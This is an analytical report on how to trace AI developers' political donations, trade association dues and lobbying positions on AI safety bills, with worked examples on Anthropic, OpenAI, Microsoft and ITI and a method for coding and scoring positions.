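Super PACs and other federal political committees file donor reports with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). These reports are among the best records of donation amounts and dates. They also list individual donors' employers, so it is easy to mistake a donation from a company's employee for one from the company.

*Anthropic*, part of an online tracker run by the AI news publication Transformer, lists corporate and employee donations separately. It shows $40 million from the company, all to the advocacy nonprofit Public First Action, and $5.29 million from employees. The employee total includes 384 contributions worth $360,074 to AnthroPAC, the company's political action committee. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that AnthroPAC registered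 with the FEC on April 3 and takes voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 per person a year. Because Anthropic set up AnthroPAC, the committee's donations are better evidence about the company than an employee's private gift to a candidate.

Larger totals often combine donations from companies and individuals. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given ahead of the 2026 midterms to industry-affiliated super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors. The donors it names include OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The total is a reasonable measure of the industry's political giving, but an analyst cannot attribute it to any one developer, and the recipients do not all want the same policies.

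On June 1, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It did not mention association dues or company donations to 501(c)(4) nonprofits. The statement does not strictly contradict Campaign Legal Center's count, which includes nonprofits as well as super PACs.

That omission matters in a dispute over one such nonprofit, Build American AI, which Leading the Future funds. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the nonprofit's director named OpenAI as one of his funders, which both OpenAI and Leading the Future denied. FEC filings are unlikely to settle the question, since such nonprofits can generally keep their donors private. The filings are also of limited use when money reaches a super PAC through a Delaware company that does not reveal its owners.

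### State and European registers

State filings matter more for AI than for many other subjects because states have passed most of the safety laws in dispute. In California, companies and associations that employ lobbyists file quarterly reports of their lobbying payments and the bills they tried to influence. They do not have to say whether they supported or opposed a bill, or how much they spent on each one. New York collects reports every two months and requires some organizations that lobby there to name their larger funders, so an association's New York filings may name members that its federal registration leaves out.

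Hearings can fill in some of what the forms omit. CalMatters' *Microsoft Corporation*, a news organization's database page rather than an official filing, matches lobbyists to the bills on which they testified. For example, it lists one lobbyist at the energy committee's hearing on SB 540 on April 21, 2025. Lobbyists who testify normally state their client's position, so a recording of the hearing may reveal that position when the quarterly report does not. The data cover 2015 to 2018 and 2023 onward, so a missing entry from 2019 to 2022 does not show that a lobbyist didn't testify.

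Wisconsin's register comes closest to measuring effort, because organizations there report what percentage of their lobbying went to each bill. In one filing for the first half of 2025, published by the State of Wisconsin, an organization reported spending $906.56 on lobbying, with 14% of its effort, or about $127, going to a bill on distributing certain material on the internet. With comparable figures for Congress, an analyst could see whether an association that endorses both safety rules and preemption works on both. But Wisconsin's register does not always show which side an organization took. The State of Wisconsin's *TechNet* lists a bill on a sales tax exemption for data centers without a position for or against it.

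The EU Transparency Register covers organizations that lobby EU institutions. Registrants update their entries at least once a year, and each entry gives an estimate of lobbying costs and lists the EU policies the organization follows and the associations it belongs to. The list of associations is useful when a developer publishes little about its memberships elsewhere. The register does not give the dues paid to each association, and registrants supply most of the information themselves.

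### What companies and associations publish

Company disclosures can go further than the law requires, sometimes after investors demand it. In *Guiding Participation in Public Policy Process US*, Microsoft promises to publish a membership list every year and to make a reasonable effort to learn what portion of payments of $25,000 or more goes to lobbying. But the list may come late. In June 2026, the newest one on Microsoft's *Public policy engagement* page was for fiscal year 2024, which ended in June 2024, so analysts could not use it to prove that Microsoft was paying an association when Illinois passed SB 315.

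The same policy states that membership does not mean Microsoft endorses all of a group's positions, but also that Microsoft will not support groups that spend "an abundance of their resources" working against its business interests and policy agenda. A single disagreement with an association would therefore be consistent with the policy, while a long campaign by the association against something Microsoft says it wants would need explaining.

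Google's list, described earlier, does not include the amount each group received. OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* has sections headed "Memberships and partnerships" and "Political action committees and 501(c)(4) organizations." It gives no names or amounts in either section, but both link to further pages.

Associations tend to announce well-known new members, as TechNet did with OpenAI, so their own pages often provide better evidence. BSA has welcomed OpenAI as a global member. A news story reposted by BSA (2024) dates this to July 2024 and also lists Microsoft as a member. BSA is not on Google's list, so an analyst who relied on that list might not have thought to check BSA.

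The Association for Advancing Automation's *OpenAI* page lists a membership tier (bronze) and a starting year (2025). If the association publishes its prices, the tier may indicate roughly what OpenAI pays. The AI Alliance describes how it plans to spend its members' combined dues through 2027, including on a public awareness campaign, but this doesn't show how any one member's money was spent.

Donors can also disclose gifts that the recipient would not have to reveal. In February 2026, Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million on July 21 and wrote that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence elections. These announcements give outsiders the amounts, dates and permitted use, far more than is available for any of the trade association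 dues discussed so far.

However, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Anthropic disclosed the restriction on use only after the publication asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer argued that, until then, politicians could have believed Public First Action had more money for elections than it did. An analyst should therefore record both the condition and when the company disclosed it.

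A developer may also acknowledge a group without explaining its own role there. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI wrote that it was proud to support the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which promotes rules on children's use of AI, but did not state an amount. Futurism reported that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition, and that organizers who endorsed the coalition's proposals said nobody had told them OpenAI founded, funded and directed it. "Support" can mean anything from a public endorsement to paying for the whole organization, so the word alone is weak evidence of how much control a company has.

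### Counting AI lobbyists

Federal lobbying reports are public and searchable, so researchers can count how many people lobby on AI. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) did this in *Generative Influence* for Public Citizen, a consumer group that favors AI regulation. They searched House lobbying disclosures from 2020 through 2025 for artificial intelligence, data centers, autonomous vehicles and related terms. In 2025, 3,570 lobbyists, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, reported work on at least one of these subjects, up from 1,332 in 2022.

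Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. There were 6,110 pairings in 2025, and 82% involved a corporation or corporate trade group. The table shows some of the clients with the most AI lobbyists.

| Client | Lobbyists who reported AI work in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | 91 |
| Microsoft | 63 |
| Meta | 55 |
| Amazon | 48 |
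| Google | 45 |
| ITI | 45 |
| Medtronic (medical devices) | 30 |
| Walmart | 28 |

The keyword search misses some lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a company that wrote "energy infrastructure" might have meant data centers, and the search would not have found it. The search terms are also broad, but this is a smaller problem because 90% of the lobbyists matched on an explicit mention of AI.

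The count is much less useful for measuring effort on safety bills. It includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI even once in a year, and most of these lobbyists also work on other subjects. Thirty people who each mention AI once in connection with medical devices count ten times as much as three people who work full time on frontier safety. Tanglis and O'Grady's full table of 31 clients includes Medtronic and Walmart but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The filings do not show which side a lobbyist was on, so the count combines lobbyists for and against a safety bill. It also covers only federal lobbying, so it does not show how hard anyone lobbied in Illinois.

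Tanglis and O'Grady's count of lobbyists who reported working on AI can help an analyst decide which groups to examine. ITI had as many of these lobbyists as Google did, so a developer's membership in ITI deserves attention. The study also lists associations that are easy to overlook. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, announced in November 2025, includes Meta, Microsoft and Google, and the Data Center Coalition includes OpenAI and Anthropic. The count does not show what the lobbyists asked for or whether Congress would have acted without them, so it cannot support Tanglis and O'Grady's claim that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI.

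### Tracing Microsoft's tie to ITI

In its fiscal year 2024 list, for example, Microsoft placed its payment to ITI in the $100,000 to $499,000 band and reported that $81,375 of it was non-deductible. Microsoft did not publish the exact amount, but an analyst can estimate it using another member's disclosure.

Accenture's *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* lists the consulting firm's ITI dues as $250,000, of which $43,750, or 17.5%, went to lobbying. Associations usually give all members the same percentage. If Microsoft's was also 17.5%, the $81,375 it paid ITI for lobbying implies a total payment of $465,000 ($81,375 ÷ 0.175). This estimate is more believable because it is a round number and falls inside Microsoft's published band. However, the two companies' fiscal years do not match exactly, and Microsoft's figure may include payments other than dues.

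An earlier list, Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY18*, places ITI in the $500,000 to $999,999 band and lists $88,603 as non-deductible. Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY21* does not include ITI among the groups listed at $100,000 or more. Microsoft may have paid ITI less than $100,000 that year, or nothing, so the lists do not prove continuous membership.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
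|---|---|---|
| Microsoft paid ITI in fiscal years 2018 and 2024 | Microsoft's lists | Documented |
| Microsoft paid ITI without interruption between those years | Not among the larger payments for 2021 | Missing |
| $81,375 of the 2024 payment was non-deductible | Microsoft's list | Documented |
| The whole 2024 payment was about $465,000 | Accenture's lobbying percentage | Inferred |
| Microsoft's LD-2 totals include part of its ITI dues | LDA guidance requires it | Inferred |
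| ITI lobbied on AI in 2025 | Tanglis and O'Grady's search of federal filings | Documented |
| Microsoft was still a member when ITI opposed the chip export bills in 2026 | The 2024 list and no report that it left | Inferred |
| Microsoft wanted ITI to oppose those bills | None | Missing |

The last two rows matter most for a gap analysis. An analyst could fill the first with a dated copy of ITI's membership page or a newer list from Microsoft. Filling the second would require meeting minutes, emails or a public statement, because none of the disclosure rules described here requires a company to report what it asked its association to do.

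Trade association dues and large donations leave different records. The table compares what is known about OpenAI's membership in TechNet and Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action.

| Fact about the tie | Where to look | OpenAI and TechNet | Anthropic and Public First Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Company lists, association member pages, press releases | Documented by TechNet | Documented by Anthropic |
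| Dates | Dated lists and announcements, saved copies of web pages | Joining announced; later payments not documented | February and July 2026 |
| Amount | Company lists; FEC filings for super PACs | Missing | $40 million |
| Board seat | Association board pages, Form 990 | Not established | Not established |
| Earmarked use | Statements by the donor or recipient | None disclosed | Public education and policy, with no election spending |

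## Establishing what a developer and an association each want

Once an analyst knows that a developer pays an association, they must next find out what each wanted on a particular bill. Federal lobbying reports usually leave this out, so the evidence comes from legislatures' records, letters and public statements. Much of it is ambiguous. An association that praises a bill's aims and asks for six changes could be a lukewarm supporter or a polite opponent. Analysts therefore need written rules clear enough that two people reading the same documents separately will usually record the same position.

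### Which evidence to trust

The best evidence addresses a specific version of a bill, is dated, and comes from someone with authority to speak for the organization. The table ranks common types of evidence by these criteria.

| Rank | Evidence | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registered position | Names the bill, and the organization chose the category itself | Gives few reasons, and "neutral" may hide a view |
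| 2 | Signed letter or veto request | Gives reasons and lists the changes wanted | May mix praise for the aim with opposition to the bill |
| 3 | Sworn testimony | Legislators can ask follow-up questions, and lying carries penalties | Often about a topic rather than a bill; many state hearings do not put witnesses under oath |
| 4 | Consultation response | Detailed, and many organizations answer the same questions | Usually concerns no particular bill |
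| 5 | Draft bill text | Shows exact wording the organization would propose | Usually private, and may be an opening offer |
| 6 | Blog post | The company approved it | Often endorses principles only, and the company can edit it later |
| 7 | Interview | May be candid | The speaker may be giving a personal view |

This ranking orders sources by how well they establish a stated position, not by how candid they are. A private draft bill may reveal more about what a company would accept than anything on its website, but it becomes a stated position only if the company publishes or confirms it. When two sources conflict, the analyst should use the higher-ranked one if both concern the same text at about the same time. Otherwise the organization may have changed its mind, and the analyst should record both.

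*CHORUS*, a dataset of positions on state bills (Hall, Basseches and colleagues, 2024), separates registered positions into those that lobbyists report in disclosure filings and those that organizations take at hearings, which committee staff usually write down. Staff have little reason to misreport a position. But organizations may be more guarded at a public hearing than in private lobbying, and the record shows their position on only that day.

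A group recorded as neutral on a bill may still have a preference. In the eight states with lobbying filings, between 17% and 67% of positions were neutral, while in hearing records the share never exceeded about 14%. In Colorado, which has both kinds of record, the share was 57.5% in lobbying filings and 7.3% in hearing records. Hall and colleagues suggest that some groups file as neutral while they negotiate a bill's wording, or to obscure what they want. Concealment is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because hearing records also include many private citizens, who rarely attend just to say they are neutral.

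Letters and testimony take more searching. Some associations collect theirs in one place, as CCIA does in a library linked from its *State Legislation* page. Other websites mix policy positions with unrelated files. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) describes a search of PDF files on the websites of organizations in the EU's lobbying register. The researchers checked 200 files at random and estimated that only about a quarter of the files they found contained policy positions. The rest included brochures, user manuals and forms.

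### What "support if amended" means

In California, committee staff list organizations' positions in their published bill analyses, and these positions often fall between support and opposition. "Support if amended" means an organization does not yet back the bill but will if legislators make certain changes. Anthropic took this position in July 2024 on SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. "Oppose unless amended" means an organization opposes the current text but will drop its opposition if it gets the changes it wants, though it may then become neutral rather than supportive.

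An organization that registers "concerns" points out problems without formally opposing the bill. A "neutral" organization takes no side, sometimes because an amendment has removed what it objected to.

Other states offer fewer choices than California. Illinois's online witness slips let people register as a proponent, an opponent or having no position. An organization that would have chosen "support if amended" in California has to pick one of these and explain the amendments it wants in a letter. The same opinion can therefore look stronger or weaker depending on the state.

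The bill's version and the date of a position matter as much as its category. If an association registers "oppose unless amended" in April, gets its amendment in May and goes neutral in June, an analyst who logs only the April entry will record it as a firm opponent of the final law, while one who logs only the June entry will miss that it changed the bill. In CHORUS, one Illinois bill has nearly 90,000 hearing positions spread over several versions, so many of the people who registered were responding to different texts.

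Each entry should include the organization, the bill number, the version, the date, the exact words or category used, and a saved copy of the source.

### A scale from −2 to +2

Before coding anyone's position, the analyst should list the main duties the bill imposes. For Illinois SB 315, these would include publishing a safety framework and hiring outside auditors. Coders can then apply the following scale to the whole bill and to each main duty.

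| Code | Meaning | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Supports the bill as written | "Support," or a letter urging legislators to pass it |
| +1 | Supports the main duties but wants other changes | "Support if amended," where the changes would leave the main duties in place |
| 0 | Says it takes no side | "Neutral" |
| −1 | Objects to part of the bill, or opposes it only in its current form | "Concerns" or "oppose unless amended" |
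| −2 | Opposes the bill outright | "Oppose," or a request for a veto |
| Blank | No position found | Silence after a documented search |

"Support if amended" gets +1 only if the requested changes would leave the bill's main duties in place. If the organization wants to delete one of them, the position gets −1. Without this rule, an association could ask legislators to remove the audit requirement from an audit bill and still count as a supporter.

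Some conditions, such as those OpenAI attached to its support for preemption, concern a whole approach rather than an amendment. If a later bill included the federal framework OpenAI asked for, coders could provisionally enter +1 until OpenAI commented on the bill itself. If a bill blocked state laws without creating a framework, they should leave the entry blank unless OpenAI said it would oppose such a bill.

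When an association supports a general principle but opposes the bill, the code should reflect its position on the bill, and a separate column should note its support for the principle. CCIA's request for a veto of SB 315 therefore gets −2, even though CCIA praised workable AI rules. Averaging the two into −1 would let organizations improve their scores by adding a friendly opening paragraph. The separate column helps identify associations that endorse regulation in general but oppose every bill.

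Coders should leave a developer's score blank if it has said nothing. If they gave it a 0 and its association a −2, they would record a two-point gap without knowing whether the two disagree. Each blank should come with a list of the places searched and the date. The bill's stage also matters, because groups that like the current law often wait to act until a bill has a real chance of passing.

An association's letter shows the association's position, not each member's. An employee's comment counts as the company's only if the employee was speaking for the company.

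Some of these choices are debatable. "Concerns" could reasonably be 0, because the organization has not opposed the bill. CHORUS uses only three values and gives "support with amendments" the same +1 as full support. That makes millions of records from different states easier to combine, but it hides much of the bargaining that matters in disputes over AI bills. Analysts who are unsure about a rule can code the data both ways and see whether their conclusions change.

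### Checking that two coders agree

Two coders should code the same sample before seeing each other's answers. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of entries they coded alike, but this can mislead when most entries fall into one category. Two people who marked almost everything "oppose" would agree most of the time even if neither read carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

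Suppose two coders classify 50 statements by associations:

| | Coder B: support | Coder B: neutral | Coder B: oppose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: support | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Coder A: neutral | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coder A: oppose | 1 | 2 | 32 | 35 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 34 | 50 |

They agree on 8 + 3 + 32 = 43 statements, or 86%. To find the agreement expected by chance, multiply the two coders' totals for each category, add the results and divide by 50²: (10 × 10 + 5 × 6 + 35 × 34) ÷ 2,500 = 0.528. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

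κ = (0.86 − 0.528) ÷ (1 − 0.528) ≈ 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" under a common rule of thumb, although the cutoffs are arbitrary.

Now suppose the coders again agreed on 43 of 50, but all 43 were "oppose." On four of the other seven, coder A marked "support" and coder B marked "oppose." On the remaining three, they did the reverse. Agreement is still 86%, but chance alone would produce about 87%, so kappa is slightly below zero. The coders have not shown that they can agree on what counts as support. This could easily happen with a sample of letters from trade associations that oppose most bills.

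On the full five-point scale, a weighted kappa is usually better, because it treats a disagreement between +2 and −2 as more serious than one between −1 and −2. Coders can discuss their disagreements and settle on a final code, but they should calculate kappa from their original answers. A high kappa shows only that the rules are clear, since two coders could agree perfectly while following a bad rule about silence.

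### What existing datasets show

Political scientists have collected interest groups' positions on bills for years, although mostly on subjects other than AI. *Bill Positions*, compiled by the transparency nonprofit MapLight, covers Congress. *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses AI models to extract or infer positions from federal lobbying reports.

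| Dataset | Where the positions come from | Size | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapLight | Company websites, press releases, hearings and other public records | More than 225,000 positions on more than 14,000 bills | 2007–2021 |
| Kim and colleagues | Federal lobbying reports | 279,104 positions on 42,475 bills | 2009–2022 |
| CHORUS, by Hall and colleagues | Lobbying filings and hearing records in 17 states | About 13 million positions | 1997–2022 |

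MapLight no longer updates its collection of bill positions. *Large-N Bill Positions Data from MapLight.org* (Lorenz, Furnas and Crosson, 2020) examined an earlier version with about 130,000 positions and warned that MapLight's research process affected which bills it covered. Even in the best-covered Congress, the collection had positions on only about a quarter of the bills that died in committee, but on a much larger share of those that advanced. Around 74% of the positions were supportive. A similar collection on AI would probably miss a lot of early opposition, since most AI bills never become law.

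*Polarized Pluralism* (Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz 2020) uses positions on bills and votes in Congress to place more than 2,600 interest groups and 950 members of Congress on one political scale. It found little conservative skew among the groups when each counted equally, but a conservative skew appeared when groups that spent more on lobbying and campaign contributions got more weight. Counting the associations that support or oppose an AI bill could similarly mislead, because it ignores how much each one spends.

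Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 classify the text of lobbying reports that contained a word such as "endorse" or "defeat." For the rest, they trained a second model on the connections among groups, lobbyists, bills and legislators. They found that positions were related to firm size and a bill's progress was strongly correlated with the positions groups took on it.

The GPT-4 labels matched human ones about 97% of the time, but only on 391 examples that two of the researchers had already labeled the same way, so this figure measures accuracy on clear cases. Of the 1,182 positions that overlapped with hand-collected data from MapLight, 91% matched. The second model was about 79% accurate overall and least accurate on opposition. It was also poor at identifying groups seeking amendments, so the researchers merged these with groups that were only monitoring a bill.

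About 70% of the positions in the dataset come from this second model, which makes them a poor basis for a gap analysis. The model assigns similar positions to groups with similar connections and past lobbying, so if a developer usually sided with its trade association, the model might give it the association's position on the one bill where they disagreed. The researchers also excluded groups with conflicting labels on the same bill, some of which may have changed their minds as the bill changed.

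CHORUS contains positions that organizations stated themselves, so an analyst does not have to guess them. Hall and colleagues grouped organizations by how they lobbied and found that the groups often matched industries, but with important exceptions, so an analyst cannot safely infer a company's position from its industry. The Institute at Brown for Environment and Society (2024) announced a free website where anyone can look up the data.

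CHORUS is a large dataset, but about two thirds of its positions come from hearing records in Arizona and Illinois, and individuals are the most common witnesses in most states. It also leaves out California and New York, and its coverage of almost every state ends by 2022, before the main disputes over AI safety bills. For AI, it is more useful as a model of how to collect the data than as a source.

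Thieme (2020), in *Moderation or Strategy?*, compared business groups' positions on bills with whom they gave money to. He used lobbying filings from Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which require or permit lobbyists to state their clients' positions. According to *‘Sophisticated Strategies’ Drive PAC Giving* (2019), the data cover almost 700 business groups and 47,000 positions on 13,000 versions of bills from 2003 to 2016.

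In *Ideology and Extremism of Interest Groups* (Thieme 2017), about 80% of corporations and trade groups took more conservative positions on bills than their donations implied. Thieme interprets this to mean that many businesses donate to politicians they disagree with in order to influence them. The measures based on donations and on bill positions were still strongly correlated, so donations give some information about a group's positions. But an analyst who used a developer's donations to fill in a missing position on a bill would often get it wrong.

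None of these datasets records which companies belong to which associations. To find gaps, an analyst would have to add that information from the membership lists and disclosures described earlier.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan consultation

A public consultation makes comparison easier because everyone answers the same request at about the same time. In February 2025, the White House asked for comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan and received 10,068. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), examines 45 of them closely, including 16 from large technology companies and six from industry associations. It also uses a language model to sort the full set into six "worldviews," such as "accelerationist" and "safety advocate."

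In the responses examined closely, companies broadly agreed on American leadership in AI and light regulation, and many wanted federal law to preempt state laws. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon put most weight on speed and competitiveness. Microsoft and IBM talked more about trust and transparency, but preferred voluntary standards. Anthropic was the exception on safety, writing that developers should have to test their systems for critical national security risks if there was evidence of such risks.

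BSA, the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce favored preemption and preferred voluntary frameworks to binding rules. Carvão and colleagues judged that associations tended to reflect the views of established technology companies rather than those of venture capital firms, which were more hostile to regulation. This fits Toenshoff's view of association positions as weighted averages. Microsoft and BSA were fairly close in these submissions. Anthropic was further from all three associations, but it is not a confirmed member of any of them, so this difference does not count as a gap.

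The full dataset is less useful for comparing companies with their associations because its coding rules placed every trade association under "civil society," together with universities, nonprofits and private individuals. That category has 9,318 comments, compared with 16 for large technology companies. Any comparison of industry and civil society based on these figures therefore wrongly counts the industry's own lobbying groups as civil society.

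The worldview labels also describe an outlook rather than a position on a measure, so coders cannot convert them to the −2 to +2 scale. Some labels depended heavily on the instructions, which required the model to classify comments about export controls or a global AI race as "national security hawk," even if they also discussed managing risk.

In a trial, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed on about 99% of institution types and 85% of worldviews. The researchers did not report kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance. If both models had put 70% of comments in the same worldview category, for example, they would have agreed at least 49% of the time by chance, and kappa could not have exceeded about 0.71. The two models may also make the same mistakes. The researchers corrected some mistakes by hand, including one where the model had treated a Microsoft engineer's comment as Microsoft's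 own.

Consultation responses also go out of date. OpenAI's response warned that a patchwork of regulations could slow innovation, and urged preemption. OpenAI backed SB 315 the following year, so an analyst who inferred its position on the bill from that response would have wrongly recorded it as opposed.

### When the stated position is not the working one

A company's private requests may differ from its public statements. Analysts usually learn of the difference only through a leak or a records request, so companies whose documents stay private will tend to look more consistent than they are.

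The EU's AI Act provides an early example. In May 2023, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told US senators that the government should license the most capable AI models. The next month, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the Act, citing documents it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. A high-risk label would have brought much stricter duties.

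OpenAI also objected to a proposed amendment that could have applied the high-risk label to systems producing realistic text or images. Microsoft and Google had likewise argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, rather than on the developers of general-purpose systems. The text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, though this does not prove that OpenAI's paper was the reason.

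OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that it had commented on the draft as it stood in 2022, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. This reply is somewhat persuasive, because Altman made his proposal eight months after the paper, and it concerned more capable models and a different government. Under the coding rules above, the paper would get −1 on the provisions it criticized, and Altman's general call for licensing would get no code. The paper and the proposal do not contradict each other, but someone who heard only Altman's testimony would not have guessed what OpenAI had asked the EU to change.

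Anthropic's draft federal bill is a harder case for the company because it covered subjects on which Anthropic had recently taken public positions. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would assess the models, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results.

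Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. His main objections were:

- **Evaluators.** They could certify themselves, with no standards or licenses. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.
- **Blocking a model.** The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
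- **Preemption.** The draft would override state frontier AI laws, including SB 315, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make blocking a model harder than under existing law.
- **Updating the rules.** Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the system.

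Hashim also found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. But he thought it put Anthropic's business interests ahead of the company's safety concerns.

Anthropic first defended the draft. A spokesperson said it reflected proposals the company had been making since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Within days, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave a longer answer, which *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Cimino wrote that some congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law.

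On preemption, Cimino restated the company's position that Congress should override state AI safety laws only with "a very strong federal standard." He promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended the courts' role as a guard against abuse but accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government could never use its power. He wrote that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

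Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who had criticized the draft, was not satisfied. He argued that a company that circulates a bill shows what it is asking for, even if it would prefer something stronger, and that this draft fell well short of a very strong standard. Cimino's explanation has some support, since he noted that some members of Congress will not pass an AI law unless it limits other regulation. That might explain why Anthropic included preemption, but not why the draft let evaluators certify themselves, which weakened the federal replacement.

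Two accounts of the draft also need checking against its text. Cimino wrote that it would not replace the government's other national security powers, while Stanciuc reported that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. Both could be right if the draft preserved those powers for other purposes, but the difference matters a great deal for judging how hard a dangerous model would be to stop.

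According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Dario Amodei said on December 7 that he had not read the draft, that the team had gone beyond its intended task, and that the company had made mistakes. The draft may therefore be better evidence of what Anthropic's policy staff were prepared to offer Congress than of what its chief executive wanted. But congressional offices received it as Anthropic's proposal, which is what matters for its effect as lobbying.

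Coders should enter these statements separately. Anthropic's code on the draft would be +2 on October 16, when its spokesperson endorsed the draft, and +1 after Cimino promised changes. Amodei's comments would need a new entry, probably blank until the company says whether it still supports the text. Anthropic's +2 on SB 315 in May should stay, with a note that five months later the company was circulating a bill that would have overridden that law.

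## Turning positions into a score

Coding a letter produces one number for one organization's position on one bill. To compare developers, an analyst has to combine many of these numbers, and a careless method can hide the gaps the analyst is looking for. The most developed method comes from climate policy, where InfluenceMap runs a database called LobbyMap. Toenshoff used InfluenceMap's scores in her study of companies and their associations. InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Scores* ranks 1,000 companies and 330 industry associations.

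### How LobbyMap scores a company

InfluenceMap collects public evidence of how a company has tried to influence climate policy. It draws on seven kinds of source:

- the company's websites
- its social media and other channels it controls
- its answers to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data from companies
- its comments to governments, some of which InfluenceMap gets through freedom of information requests
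- reports in established media
- statements by its chief executive or chair
- its financial filings and calls with investors

Government lobbying registers and paid advertising are not yet among the sources, although InfluenceMap is considering both.

InfluenceMap puts each item under one of 13 topics, which it calls queries. Four are general, such as whether the company accepts the need for climate regulation. Seven cover types of policy, such as carbon taxes and emissions trading, and two cover how openly the company reports its lobbying. Sources and topics form a grid, so a car maker's response to a government consultation on exhaust standards goes in the cell for consultations and emission rules.

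When a company comments on a specific government proposal, scorers use the proposal as the benchmark for measuring the company's support, as long as the government is still a party to the 2015 Paris climate agreement and the proposal is consistent with climate science. Otherwise they use the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, on how to limit warming to 1.5°C. The proposal must also still reflect the government's original intent. Without this rule, a company that had weakened a bill could earn points for supporting the weak version.

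LobbyMap scores each item from −2 to +2. It gives −1 for supporting a policy "with major caveats" that would weaken it. Unlike the scale for AI bills in the previous section, it also gives +1 for general support and 0 for an unclear position.

InfluenceMap then averages the items in each cell, giving more weight to important and recent ones. According to InfluenceMap (2024), a version of the methodology written for investors, evidence from the past one or two years counts heavily, evidence over three years old counts for little, and anything over five years old is excluded. The cells are weighted too, with government consultations and executives' statements counting most among the sources, and specific policies counting more than general statements. These weights vary by industry, so emission standards count more for a car maker.

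If scorers find nothing for a cell, InfluenceMap sets that cell's weight to zero and spreads the weight over the other cells for that topic. This avoids penalizing companies for ignoring policies that don't affect them. But a company that goes quiet when its views are unpopular gets a score based only on what it was willing to say.

The result is the organization score, which runs from 0 (full opposition to climate policy in line with the science) to 100 (full support). Scores above 75 indicate broad support, and scores below 50 indicate increasing opposition.

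InfluenceMap calls its algorithm proprietary, and the current methodology describes the calculation in words, without formulas. The description amounts to a weighted average of the cell scores, x̄, which must lie between −2 and +2. The simplest way to convert this to a scale of 0 to 100 would be:

Organization score = 100 × (x̄ + 2) ÷ 4

An average of 0 then gives 50 and an average of +1 gives 75, which fits InfluenceMap's interpretation of those scores. An older, undated InfluenceMap document used a different method. In its example, a company earned 71 of a possible 186 points across 93 cells, for a score of 38%. The conversion above would give the same company 69%. A score of 38% suggests opposition and 69% suggests mixed engagement, so users have good reason to want the actual formula.

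A separate measure, engagement intensity, estimates how actively an organization lobbies on climate, whichever side it takes. A score above 12 means the organization is active, and one above 25 means it is highly active. Below 5, InfluenceMap considers the evidence too limited for an organization score. A similar measure for AI would help analysts detect the gaps in effort described earlier, but they would have to measure intensity separately for each part of a position, such as safety duties and preemption.

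### Adding the company's associations

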